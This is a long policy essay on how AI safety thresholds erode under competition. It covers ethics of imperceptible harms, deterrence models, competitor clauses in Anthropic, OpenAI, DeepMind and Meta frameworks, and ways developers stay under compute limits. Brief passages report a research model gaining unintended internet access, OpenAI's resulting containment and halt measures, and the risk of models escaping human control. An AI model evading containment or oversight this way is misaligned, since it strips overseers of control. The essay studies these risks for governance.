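The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which departures from a rule gradually become an organisation's ordinary practice. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she describes an "incremental descent into poor judgment" and argues that it was caused by mistake rather than misconduct. In her account, each review of the seals compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, so NASA changed its standard without noticing. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she insists that nobody was "playing 'Russian roulette'", because engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced them that it was safe to fly.

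AI developers can make the same error, because a release that is not followed by a disaster looks like evidence that the next one will be safe too. The original standard is also harder to trace when there are many developers. An auditor at NASA could have found it in the agency's own reviews, but if ten companies have each relaxed a standard in reply to the previous company, the reasoning is scattered through ten sets of confidential files.

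*Challenger* is a single case, and people studied it because it ended in disaster. Organisations also relax standards that were too strict, but sociologists rarely write books about those cases. So *Challenger* shows that competent people can drift past a safety limit without planning to, but not how often they do.

### "Others did it first"

A shared baseline also gives developers an excuse. A developer accused of passing a threshold can reply that a competitor passed it earlier, so its own release made no difference.

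Developers sometimes have a point when they say their model adds no risk because a competitor's is already available. According to Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London non-profit, this holds for deliberate misuse only if criminals know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and would get no extra help from using both models together. The third condition is the least likely to hold, because models have different strengths. The excuse is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot that does the same will reach more patients. And if each of two models has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, having both roughly doubles the chance of an escape.

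The excuse can be arithmetically correct and still lead to disaster. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* imagined three developers, each with an 80 per cent chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. The first to succeed would have a 10 per cent chance of having made it safe. The overall chance of catastrophe is about 89 per cent, against 86 per cent with two developers and 72 per cent with one. The third developer can fairly claim to add only three percentage points. But any of the three could call itself the third, and if they all stopped, the risk would fall from 89 per cent to zero. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the same problem with counting the risk from systems that competitors are expected to build, since each company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

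The excuse also has a fairness version, which is harder to answer. If the government punishes one of ten companies for conduct that all ten engaged in, it has to explain why it chose that one. Judges and voters may take the company's side, which raises r. If the cost of retaliating rises from 3 to 4 in the earlier example, the spillover needed rises from 9 to about 15 per cent. An arbitrary choice could also reduce the spillover, because the other nine may conclude that the punished company was merely unlucky.

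The officials would have the strongest case against a late release, such as the eighth, which took the best score past 50. But by then there is less left to protect. With two slices still to come, the required spillover under the same formula is about 57 per cent. Punishing the first release would have the greatest future benefit, but it would be the hardest to defend in court.

Courts have faced a version of this problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends his career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that he would have fallen ill anyway. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold all five operators liable, even though none could have prevented his cancer alone. The example shows that courts can reject this defence, but the comparison is imperfect because each operator failed in a duty to protect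 its workers, while an AI developer may have broken no rule.

### Can a step nobody notices matter?

In the hospital example, each release added four tasks, and two runs of the same test could differ by five. A developer could therefore claim that its release made no detectable difference to anybody, which is a bolder defence than the excuse about competitors.

Philosophers have argued about this kind of defence for decades. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. In the "bad old days", each torturer turned up the current on one victim in a thousand imperceptible steps, until the victim was in severe pain. Under the new arrangement, each torturer presses a button that raises the current by one such step for all thousand victims. The victims end up in the same pain, but no torturer has made any of them feel noticeably worse. Parfit thought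 it absurd to conclude that these "Harmless Torturers" do nothing wrong.

Parfit offered two explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. One is that harms can be real even when they are too small to notice, so each torturer inflicts a thousand tiny harms. The other is based on what the torturers do together. Parfit accepted the first but thought it better to rely on the second, because many people reject the idea of imperceptible harms. To test this, he imagined a single torturer who comes to work alone, finds the victims already in pain from natural causes, and presses his button once, with the usual undetectable effect. Parfit was inclined to call this wrong, but he knew many people who disagreed.

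On the group explanation, each person acts wrongly if he knows that enough others will act in the same way to cause the harm. A company that excuses itself by pointing to nine competitors doing the same thing therefore gives evidence against itself, because it shows that it knew it was part of a group. The excuse works only if the company's model truly duplicates what is already available. Such a model is like the extra pint in another of Parfit's cases, where altruists pour pints of water into a cart for thirsty men, and any pint added after the cart is full runs down the drain.

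*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) tries to avoid appealing to groups by arguing that many supposedly harmless acts are really gambles. In Kagan's example, a butcher orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who doesn't know the running total has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. On average, each purchase causes one more chicken to suffer. The same holds for any triggering number T, since a 1 in T chance of causing T units of harm has an expected harm of one unit.

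Suppose criminal gangs will start attacking hospitals once the best model passes some unknown score between 20 and 60, with every score in that range equally likely. The attacks would cost $500 million. Ten developers each release a model that raises the best score by four points, so each release has a 1 in 10 chance of setting off the attacks and an expected cost of $50 million. Nine of the ten releases will not trigger the attacks, but no developer knows in advance whether its release will be one of them. Kagan accepted that someone who knows their act will trigger nothing does not have this reason to refrain, which would excuse a developer whose model is far behind the best.

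Kagan also denied that Parfit's case is possible as described. A victim says that he is in no pain with no switches on, and that he is in pain with a thousand on. His answer must change somewhere between two neighbouring settings, so at least one step is noticeable. Officials who accept a score of 20 and reject 60 are in the same position, because their verdict has to change at some release.

Even if the answers vary from day to day, like results on the hospital test, so that no particular step flips them, each step still makes a "yes" slightly more likely. The testers could measure this difference by running the test 25 times on each model and averaging the results. Random variation would fall from about five tasks to about one, so a gain of four would stand out.

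Shrader-Frechette (1987) likewise preferred to analyze tiny effects on many people with probabilistic risk assessment, the method engineers use for rare failures. Parfit had used a nuclear example to show why small chances should not be ignored. If 100 reactors each contain 1,000 components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any day, there would be a catastrophe about every ten days.

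A deterrer should therefore set i to the expected harm of a step, even when the test shows no change. Punishing the step may still not be worthwhile, because a release can be wrong and have an expected cost of $50 million, yet cost less to tolerate than to prosecute.

### Whether many developers can check each other

Having many developers also helps the deterrer in some ways. Spain had to guess which intrusions into Florida were official American policy, but a regulator watching ten companies can compare their published test results and see the best score climbing. A company that has obeyed a rule also has a strong reason to report a competitor that hasn't. Developers sometimes examine each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Outsiders can also compare company safety policies, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) does.

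Such comparisons help only if somebody makes them using honest information. *Silent Revision* (2026) studies undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, which suggests that outsiders can't rely on company announcements. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could let total risk rise undetected across the industry. Seeing the trend is not enough by itself, since the hospital officials had all ten scores and still could not decide whom to punish.

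A more hopeful idea is that competition improves safety, because a company that shows it can succeed while being careful puts pressure on the rest. Anthropic popularised this idea as a "race to the top". *Don't rely on a race to the top* grants that competition can help when unreliable models annoy customers. That pressure is much weaker when the harm falls on somebody else. A customer who likes a coding assistant may never learn that it also helped a gang break into a hospital.

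The best argument on this side comes from the developers' incentives. In Maass's model, a challenger who hopes to take all ten slices will go ahead even if retaliation is certain, unless the punishment exceeds 11.5. One developer among ten can expect only its own share, worth 2 now and 1.8 later, so a certain punishment of about 1.8 would stop it. With the original punishment of 4, it will hold back whenever it thinks the chance of retaliation is above about 60 per cent. Dividing the gains gives the deterrer less reason to punish each developer, but it also makes each developer much easier to deter.

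Whether that helps depends on what the developers expect of one another. Suppose the regulator can afford only two cases a year and picks at random among those who break the rule. If three developers break it, each faces a 67 per cent chance of punishment and would do better to comply. If four break it, the chance falls to 50 per cent and each does better by breaking it. So with the same regulator and the same fine, either nobody breaks the rule or all ten do, because a developer who expects at least three others to break it does better by joining them.

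Mark Kleiman, who studied crime policy, described this kind of tipping in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009). He and Beau Kilmer had shown that a temporary increase in enforcement can have a lasting effect if it tips the group from the bad state to the good one. More enforcement can also mean less punishment in total, because fewer people break the rule. The group can tip the other way too, and a few developers who think the rest are about to ignore a threshold can be enough to cause it.

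## Have AI companies loosened their safety thresholds because others moved first?

Since 2023, the largest AI companies have published safety frameworks that include some of their expectations of one another. They also publish their revisions, so outsiders can compare versions and see when a promise began to depend on competitors.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all written conditions into their frameworks that tie their safeguards to what competitors do. There is much less evidence that any of them has loosened its safeguards because a competitor had already dropped its own. When Anthropic made the biggest change, in February 2026, it wrote that the situation it was worried about had "not yet arisen".

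### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. The company pledged not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels, and it restated the pledge in the second version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). Each range of capability required a matching set of safeguards, known as an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company promised to pause if it couldn't put the next set in place in time.

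The 2023 policy made one exception based on competitors' behavior, for what Anthropic called an "extreme emergency". As Williams and colleagues recount, the exception applied only if another developer was scaling up so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and if AI was useful for stopping it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

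OpenAI published its own framework later in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Neither framework, in its first version, compared the company's models with those of competitors. Up to this point, the companies had influenced one another to add safeguards.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the emergency exception with a broader clause. By the end of April 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI had each published a framework that allowed some comparison with other available models, although Amazon's and Microsoft's wording is vague. Four of those frameworks appeared in February 2025. The companies may have copied one another, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers a more mundane explanation, which is that companies had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework.

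| Company and date of text | What the clause allows | Conditions | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lowering its required safeguards | Another developer has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. | Replaced in February 2026 |
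| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjusting the safeguards it requires for the capability concerned | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a "High" or "Critical" model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must announce it, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove it. | Yes, as of June 2026 |
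| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Adjusting recommended security levels | The model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security, or the benefits of releasing its weights outweigh the risks. | Yes, as of October 2025 |
| Meta, February 2025 | Treating a model as below the "critical" threshold | The catastrophe in question could happen without this particular model. | Yes, as of October 2025 |

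In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It deleted that line in September but kept the security clause in the table and a statement that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them.

OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding, and they require it to be at least as careful as the competitor it is responding to. But the least careful competitor sets that minimum. If that competitor has released an open-weight model with hardly any safeguards, almost any safeguard from OpenAI would meet the requirement.

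Meta's test can exclude a dangerous model because another model has the same ability. If one model can already guide a novice through a catastrophic attack, a second model with that ability would not meet Meta's definition, because the attack could happen without it. If two such models came out on the same day, neither would meet it. Williams and colleagues note that Meta has not made clear how it applies the test.

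To use any of these clauses honestly, a company would need to know how capable a competitor's model is and how strong its safeguards are. Companies struggle to determine this for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was still working out whether the model had passed the relevant threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

The clauses also become easier to trigger as the number of developers grows, because one careless competitor is enough. If each competitor independently has an 80 per cent chance of matching a company's safeguards (an invented figure), the chance that at least one falls short is 20 per cent with one competitor and 87 per cent with nine.

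By October 2025, the companies had clauses that let them loosen their safeguards, but Williams and colleagues described no case in which a company had used one, and there was no public sign that any had.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever other companies do from those it thinks the whole industry would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and not hard commitments.

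Anthropic has dropped its general promise to pause, but it still commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
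- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that case. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies when a competitor is close behind and careless, the situation that worries most people. The second also becomes less likely to apply as the number of competitors grows. Using the invented figure of an 80 per cent chance that any one competitor is careful, all of them would be careful 80 per cent of the time if there were one, 51 per cent if there were three, and 13 per cent if there were nine.

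Anthropic dropped the 2024 clause on lowering safeguards along with the structure it belonged to. The company may still cite marginal risk to justify going ahead, but it must follow more procedure than before. If it judges that the industry is imposing a high absolute level of risk, it must publish a comparison with competitors, explain how much the comparison influenced its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, must both approve. The policy's changelog records no later change to these rules up to July 2026.

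In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for it. First, its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the American government had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

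Anthropic's policy describes a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the careless developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic emphasized competition more in its statements to the press. Firstpost quotes its statement to Business Insider citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's remark to TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

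These accounts are compatible, because a competitor can race ahead on capability without having abandoned its safeguards. They mean that Anthropic loosened its commitment because of what it expected others to do. This is the tipping problem again, since a developer that waits for proof that others are cheating may be the last to find out, but acting on suspicion helps push the others into cheating.

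Anthropic's best defence is that it amended the policy openly, which at least lets outsiders see that the line has moved. The worse option was to keep the promise to pause but set the still-undefined higher levels so loosely that it would always comply. The company considered this and rejected it as contrary to the policy's spirit.

A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that Anthropic employees had never described the original commitment as conditional on competitors, and that the company could have written it that way from the start. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now put no value on any such promise. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would easily discard these policies once they became inconvenient, because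 investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the rewrite as confirmation of that prediction.

The company's removal of its commitment only partly confirms Hermle and Leicht's prediction. They expected pressure from investors, and the published reasons also include an unsettled science of testing and the lack of a regulator. But the company wrote those reasons itself, and no company is likely to list its investors among them.

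### The review of July 2026

On 7 July 2026, news outlets reported on an outside review of AI companies' safety commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated commitments to pause if their systems approached danger thresholds.

The review is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, an American non-profit, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts gave letter grades for the domains they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

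| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Previous grade (winter 2025) | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C− |

The finding that companies weakened their pledges comes from the reviewers' written comments, not from the grades. Of the four companies, one fell by a grade step, one rose by a step and two stayed the same. Anthropic earned the best mark for its framework even though one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also said OpenAI's framework left room to adjust requirements according to what competitors do, Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta had backslid on its own commitments.

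The institute also campaigns against a race to superintelligence, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition. However, its reviewers are independent academics and policy experts, and the clauses themselves support their comments on Anthropic and OpenAI.

WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that the companies had "quietly" backed away from their commitments. This is unfair to Anthropic, which announced its rewrite, explained it at length and published a changelog. OpenAI published its clause too. Anyone who read the documents could see the changes, so this is a different problem from the undisclosed revisions that *Silent Revision* studied.

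The index's reviewers found that companies rarely state their thresholds in numbers, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. A company with a vague threshold has little need to amend it, because it can decide each time that its latest model is below it.

### Restraint in the second half of 2026

After the review, the companies acted more cautiously than their documents suggest. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to the Axios article *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

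*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes what the company changed afterwards. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. The Future of Life Institute had asked for something similar in July, after OpenAI disclosed that broad internal use had begun before external testing finished.

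OpenAI paused in September without waiting for competitors to stop first, although both it and Anthropic had set that condition when they endorsed the idea of a pause earlier in the year. The institute pointed out that neither had offered to go first. The September pause was much smaller than the one they had discussed. It lasted eleven days and followed a fault in OpenAI's own containment, so it is good evidence that a company will stop after its own accident but weak evidence that it would stop on reaching a threshold.

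OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels named in its clause on competitors. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, reported that both models broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and said that this supported OpenAI's rating. A company trying to creep past its own threshold would more likely have claimed to be uncertain and chosen the lower level. The rating could still help erode thresholds elsewhere, since competitors with similar clauses can now cite a model that OpenAI calls critical.

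Anthropic became more cautious too. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says that the company activated part of its safety policy in November, shortly before its stock market listing. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

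The February rewrite warned that pausing development alone could make the world less safe. The November pause covers only general release, however, so Anthropic can keep building models and doing safety research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable, and argues for slowing down under rules that would bind the whole industry.

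Anthropic could pause without being bound by any published commitment to delay. It has stated in its policy since April 2026 that it may pause in situations those commitments don't cover, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Such a pause can be as real as one the 2023 policy would have required, but the company can end it whenever it likes, and outsiders have no rule for predicting the next one.

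Amodei still believes in the race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This is his own account, and the published frameworks suggest a weaker effect. Stelling (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks and found that a company that adopted every leading practice its peers already used would score 51 per cent, almost three times the median. Most companies had therefore not adopted many of the good practices their competitors used.

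### Telling pressure from evidence

A company might loosen a threshold because of its competitors, because new evidence shows less danger, or because the rule is hard to follow. Outsiders can get some evidence of whether competitors influenced the decision by removing every mention of them from the company's stated reasons and checking whether the argument still works.

Without competitors, OpenAI's 2025 clause would have no justification, since it is only about them. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is a mixed case, because Anthropic could still say that its tests were ambiguous and the strictest safeguards out of reach. But ambiguity about whether a model is dangerous is normally a reason to keep the safeguard, and Anthropic had treated it that way with Claude Opus 4. Difficulty in complying is a reason to change a promise, but it doesn't show that the danger has fallen. The rewrite therefore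 counts as erosion by the test set out earlier, although Anthropic made it before its models had reached the higher levels.

Anthropic mostly justified its other amendments without mentioning competitors. In October 2024, for example, it changed its threshold for autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without help. Reaching the threshold would now prompt more tests instead of stricter safeguards. Anthropic explained that models at that level would not need the stricter standard, which is a claim about danger that could be checked against the tests behind it.

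In the same revision, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between evaluations from three months to six. It argued that the longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing, which may well be true. The company also disclosed in its log of updates, Anthropic (2026), that its latest evaluations had finished three days late.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic made another amendment, narrowing its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it activated ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said the dangers in question came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and hardly depended on the few employees able to steal a model. That reason has nothing to do with competitors and may be correct, but the timing suggests that the difficulty of meeting the original standard played some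 part.

Revisions that respond to evidence should tighten thresholds about as readily as they loosen them, whereas competitive pressure would mainly loosen them. Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its thresholds. It added one for AI research ability in 2024 and one for help to state weapons programmes in 2025. In May 2026, it changed its threshold for novel biological weapons in both directions. The February text covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the model must be able to stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists, which loosens the threshold, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19, which tightens it.

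The threshold for automated AI research is the hardest to classify. Anthropic worded it in three ways between February and July 2026. In February a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. By July progress had to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it had seen without much help from AI. In its example, if computing power and better algorithms together normally multiply a model's effective resources by 9 in a year, the increase would now have to be about 81-fold. A model could also meet the threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

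The July version also settled a disputed case, in which AI tools speed research up enormously but other obstacles slow it by as much, so overall progress stays steady. Anthropic decided that this does not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch runaway improvement. An outsider could reasonably call this a clarification, but could equally say that the company had ruled out the case it was most likely to face soon. Anthropic did at least disclose the change, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on it.

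The timing of a company's amendments would be better evidence. If competitive pressure causes loosening, amendments should follow competitors' releases more closely than they follow the company's own test results, and internal records of who proposed each change, and when, would show this. A company under pressure should also tighten again once its competitors do. This can be tested at Anthropic, which has committed to a "significant effort" to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and no more expensive. Anthropic's own progress does not seem to depend on competitors alone. It set itself the goal of building an internal method of finding flaws in its safeguards that would match its public bounty programme, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October, almost three months early.

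### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, having removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent, still above its predecessor's 33 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that by early December the model led all open-weight models on one independent index.

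The filter was a real sacrifice, since the filtered model fails 19 per cent of the tasks, twice as many as it would have failed otherwise. But it still scores 48 points higher than the model Moonshot's users already had. Without the filter the score would have risen by 57.5 points, so the filter cancelled about a sixth of the increase. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general programming skill, which a company cannot filter out without ruining the product.

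A government that had announced a fixed limit of 50 for open-weight models would have an easy case, because Kimi would be over it with or without the filter. Under a shared baseline, Moonshot could point to American models that break into hardened networks. That comparison would ignore the American companies' ability to monitor their users and switch off accounts. Nobody can do this with downloaded weights, and anyone who has them can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

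Competition is a poor explanation for the filter, since the filter made the model worse at something that models compete on. Moonshot's stated concern about misuse fits better, though the company may also have wanted to reassure foreign customers or governments. Competition is a more plausible motive for releasing the weights, because developers of open-weight models win users by offering the most capable model that anyone can download. To separate the motives, an investigator would want to know whether Moonshot had chosen a maximum acceptable score before it saw the 81, and whether it would have withheld the weights at 90.5. A maximum chosen beforehand would be a threshold, whereas accepting 81 because the filtered model happened to score that would mean Moonshot had fitted the limit to the result.

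Kimi could also lead a competitor to invoke its clause. To invoke its own, OpenAI would have to confirm that another developer had released a model with "High" or "Critical" capability and without comparable safeguards. This is normally very difficult because competitors keep their models and safeguards private. With an open-weight model, OpenAI could download the weights and test them itself, and could be certain that no one was monitoring the users. It could also easily remain more protective than Moonshot. The remaining obstacle would be the requirement that the change not meaningfully increase overall risk, which OpenAI would judge for itself. But it would have to announce the decision, so if any company loosens a safeguard because of Kimi under rules like these, outsiders should not have to infer the cause.

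## Which AI thresholds can be passed by degrees?

Some thresholds wear down faster than others because of where and how the deterrer drew them. Altman argued in his dissertation that a red line is especially vulnerable to faits accomplis if it has any of four weaknesses. In 2017 he and the political scientist Nicholas Miller applied the theory to governments trying to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons, and described the weak red lines as arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete. Each weakness is a kind of grey area, like the islands and unclear borders that two-thirds of land grabs targeted.

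A threshold is arbitrary if little changes when it is crossed. Nuclear inspectors call uranium "highly enriched" once it contains 20 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, but uranium at 19.9 per cent is almost as useful to a bomb-maker as uranium at 20.1 per cent. A government that threatens sanctions at 20 per cent will have trouble explaining why the last fraction of a point mattered.

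An imprecise line leaves room to argue about whether anyone has crossed it. Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East, and in 1968 its ambassador in Washington maintained that an untested and unannounced bomb did not count as introduced. American officials have been vague too. Brewer and Miller report in *A Redline for Iran?* that President Biden's special envoy said the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's nuclear advances got "too close for comfort".

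If a line is unverifiable, the deterrer can't tell when somebody crosses it. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began enriching uranium in secret, and foreign governments learned the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. If a line is incomplete, a developer can reach the same capability by a route the line doesn't cover. In the 1970s France abandoned the sale of a plutonium plant to Pakistan under pressure from the United States, but Pakistan made its bomb fuel with uranium centrifuges instead.

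All four weaknesses come in degrees, and a state that crosses a weak line may have had other reasons. A precise line can also be arbitrary. The 20 per cent line is exact but sits in the middle of a smooth curve. A nuclear test is a natural break, because both sides can recognise it without agreeing on a number. A line against testing is still incomplete, since South Africa built several bombs without announcing a test.

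The four kinds of AI threshold that governments and companies discuss most have different weaknesses.

| Threshold | What it measures | Who can see it | How a developer can advance without crossing it | Natural break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used to train a model | The developer, its cloud provider, regulators with a right to ask | Better algorithms, reuse of existing models, more computing when the model runs | No |
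| Dangerous-capability tests | Success on tasks that stand in for a real attack | The developer and any testers it lets in | Small gains within the margin of error; tools and repeated attempts that the test leaves out | Rarely |
| Intelligence recursion | How much AI research still needs people | Mostly the developer | Automating more while keeping a person nominally in charge | Perhaps, at the very end |
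| Release of open weights | Whether anyone can download the model | Everyone | Selling access without releasing; releasing models each slightly stronger than the last | Yes, for each model |

### Training compute

The clearest AI thresholds in law are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and the developer must then carry out safety evaluations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A US executive order, since revoked, used the same number (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*). None of these rules forbids crossing the threshold, but a developer that crosses it takes on duties and risks punishment for neglecting them.

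A compute threshold is precise, and outsiders may be able to check it. Training a leading model occupies a large cluster of chips, which is hard to hide from the company that owns the building. The European Commission can also now enforce the European threshold. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

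But 10²⁵ operations is a round number, and no particular danger begins there. Developers also learn to get more out of each operation, so they can train stronger models within the same limit every year. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

The research group Epoch AI has measured a related quantity, the price of getting a given benchmark score from a finished model. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that this price falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of doctoral-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

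Epoch's figure doesn't transfer directly because it is for running a model, while the legal limits are for training one. A price can also fall because a company accepts a smaller profit. Still, 13-fold is within the range of estimates for training and is a reasonable middle case. The table below follows a developer that never exceeds 10²⁵ operations. It shows how much compute its model would have needed with the methods of two years earlier.

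| Assumed yearly fall in compute needed | Fall over two years | A run of 10²⁵ now matches an older run of |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| 13-fold | 169-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 60-fold | 3,600-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁸ |

In the middle case, the developer's model complies with the European limit, although training it would once have taken 17 times California's limit. Its effective compute is 169 times the European limit, but this doesn't mean it is 169 times as capable, since capability has no unit. To keep the European limit at the same level of capability, officials would have to lower it to about 6 × 10²² operations. That is roughly a fifth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and a limit that low would cover a great many small developers that nobody is worried about.

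Many developers produce this drift together. If ten of them each found a method that cut the compute needed by 23 per cent in a year, and all ten adopted one another's methods, the compute needed would fall more than 13-fold. This collective erosion is unusual because nobody has broken or amended the limit, so the government has no breach to punish and no change of policy to object to. It can't take the methods back either, and *The Closing Window* rates continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse.

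A developer can also stay under the line on purpose. Ansari relays four known techniques: fine-tuning a smaller model (training it further on a little more data), reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending more compute when the model answers. He suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ if the model reasons at length or tries repeatedly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. California counts later fine-tuning towards its total, but an extra 1 per cent will rarely push a model over the limit.

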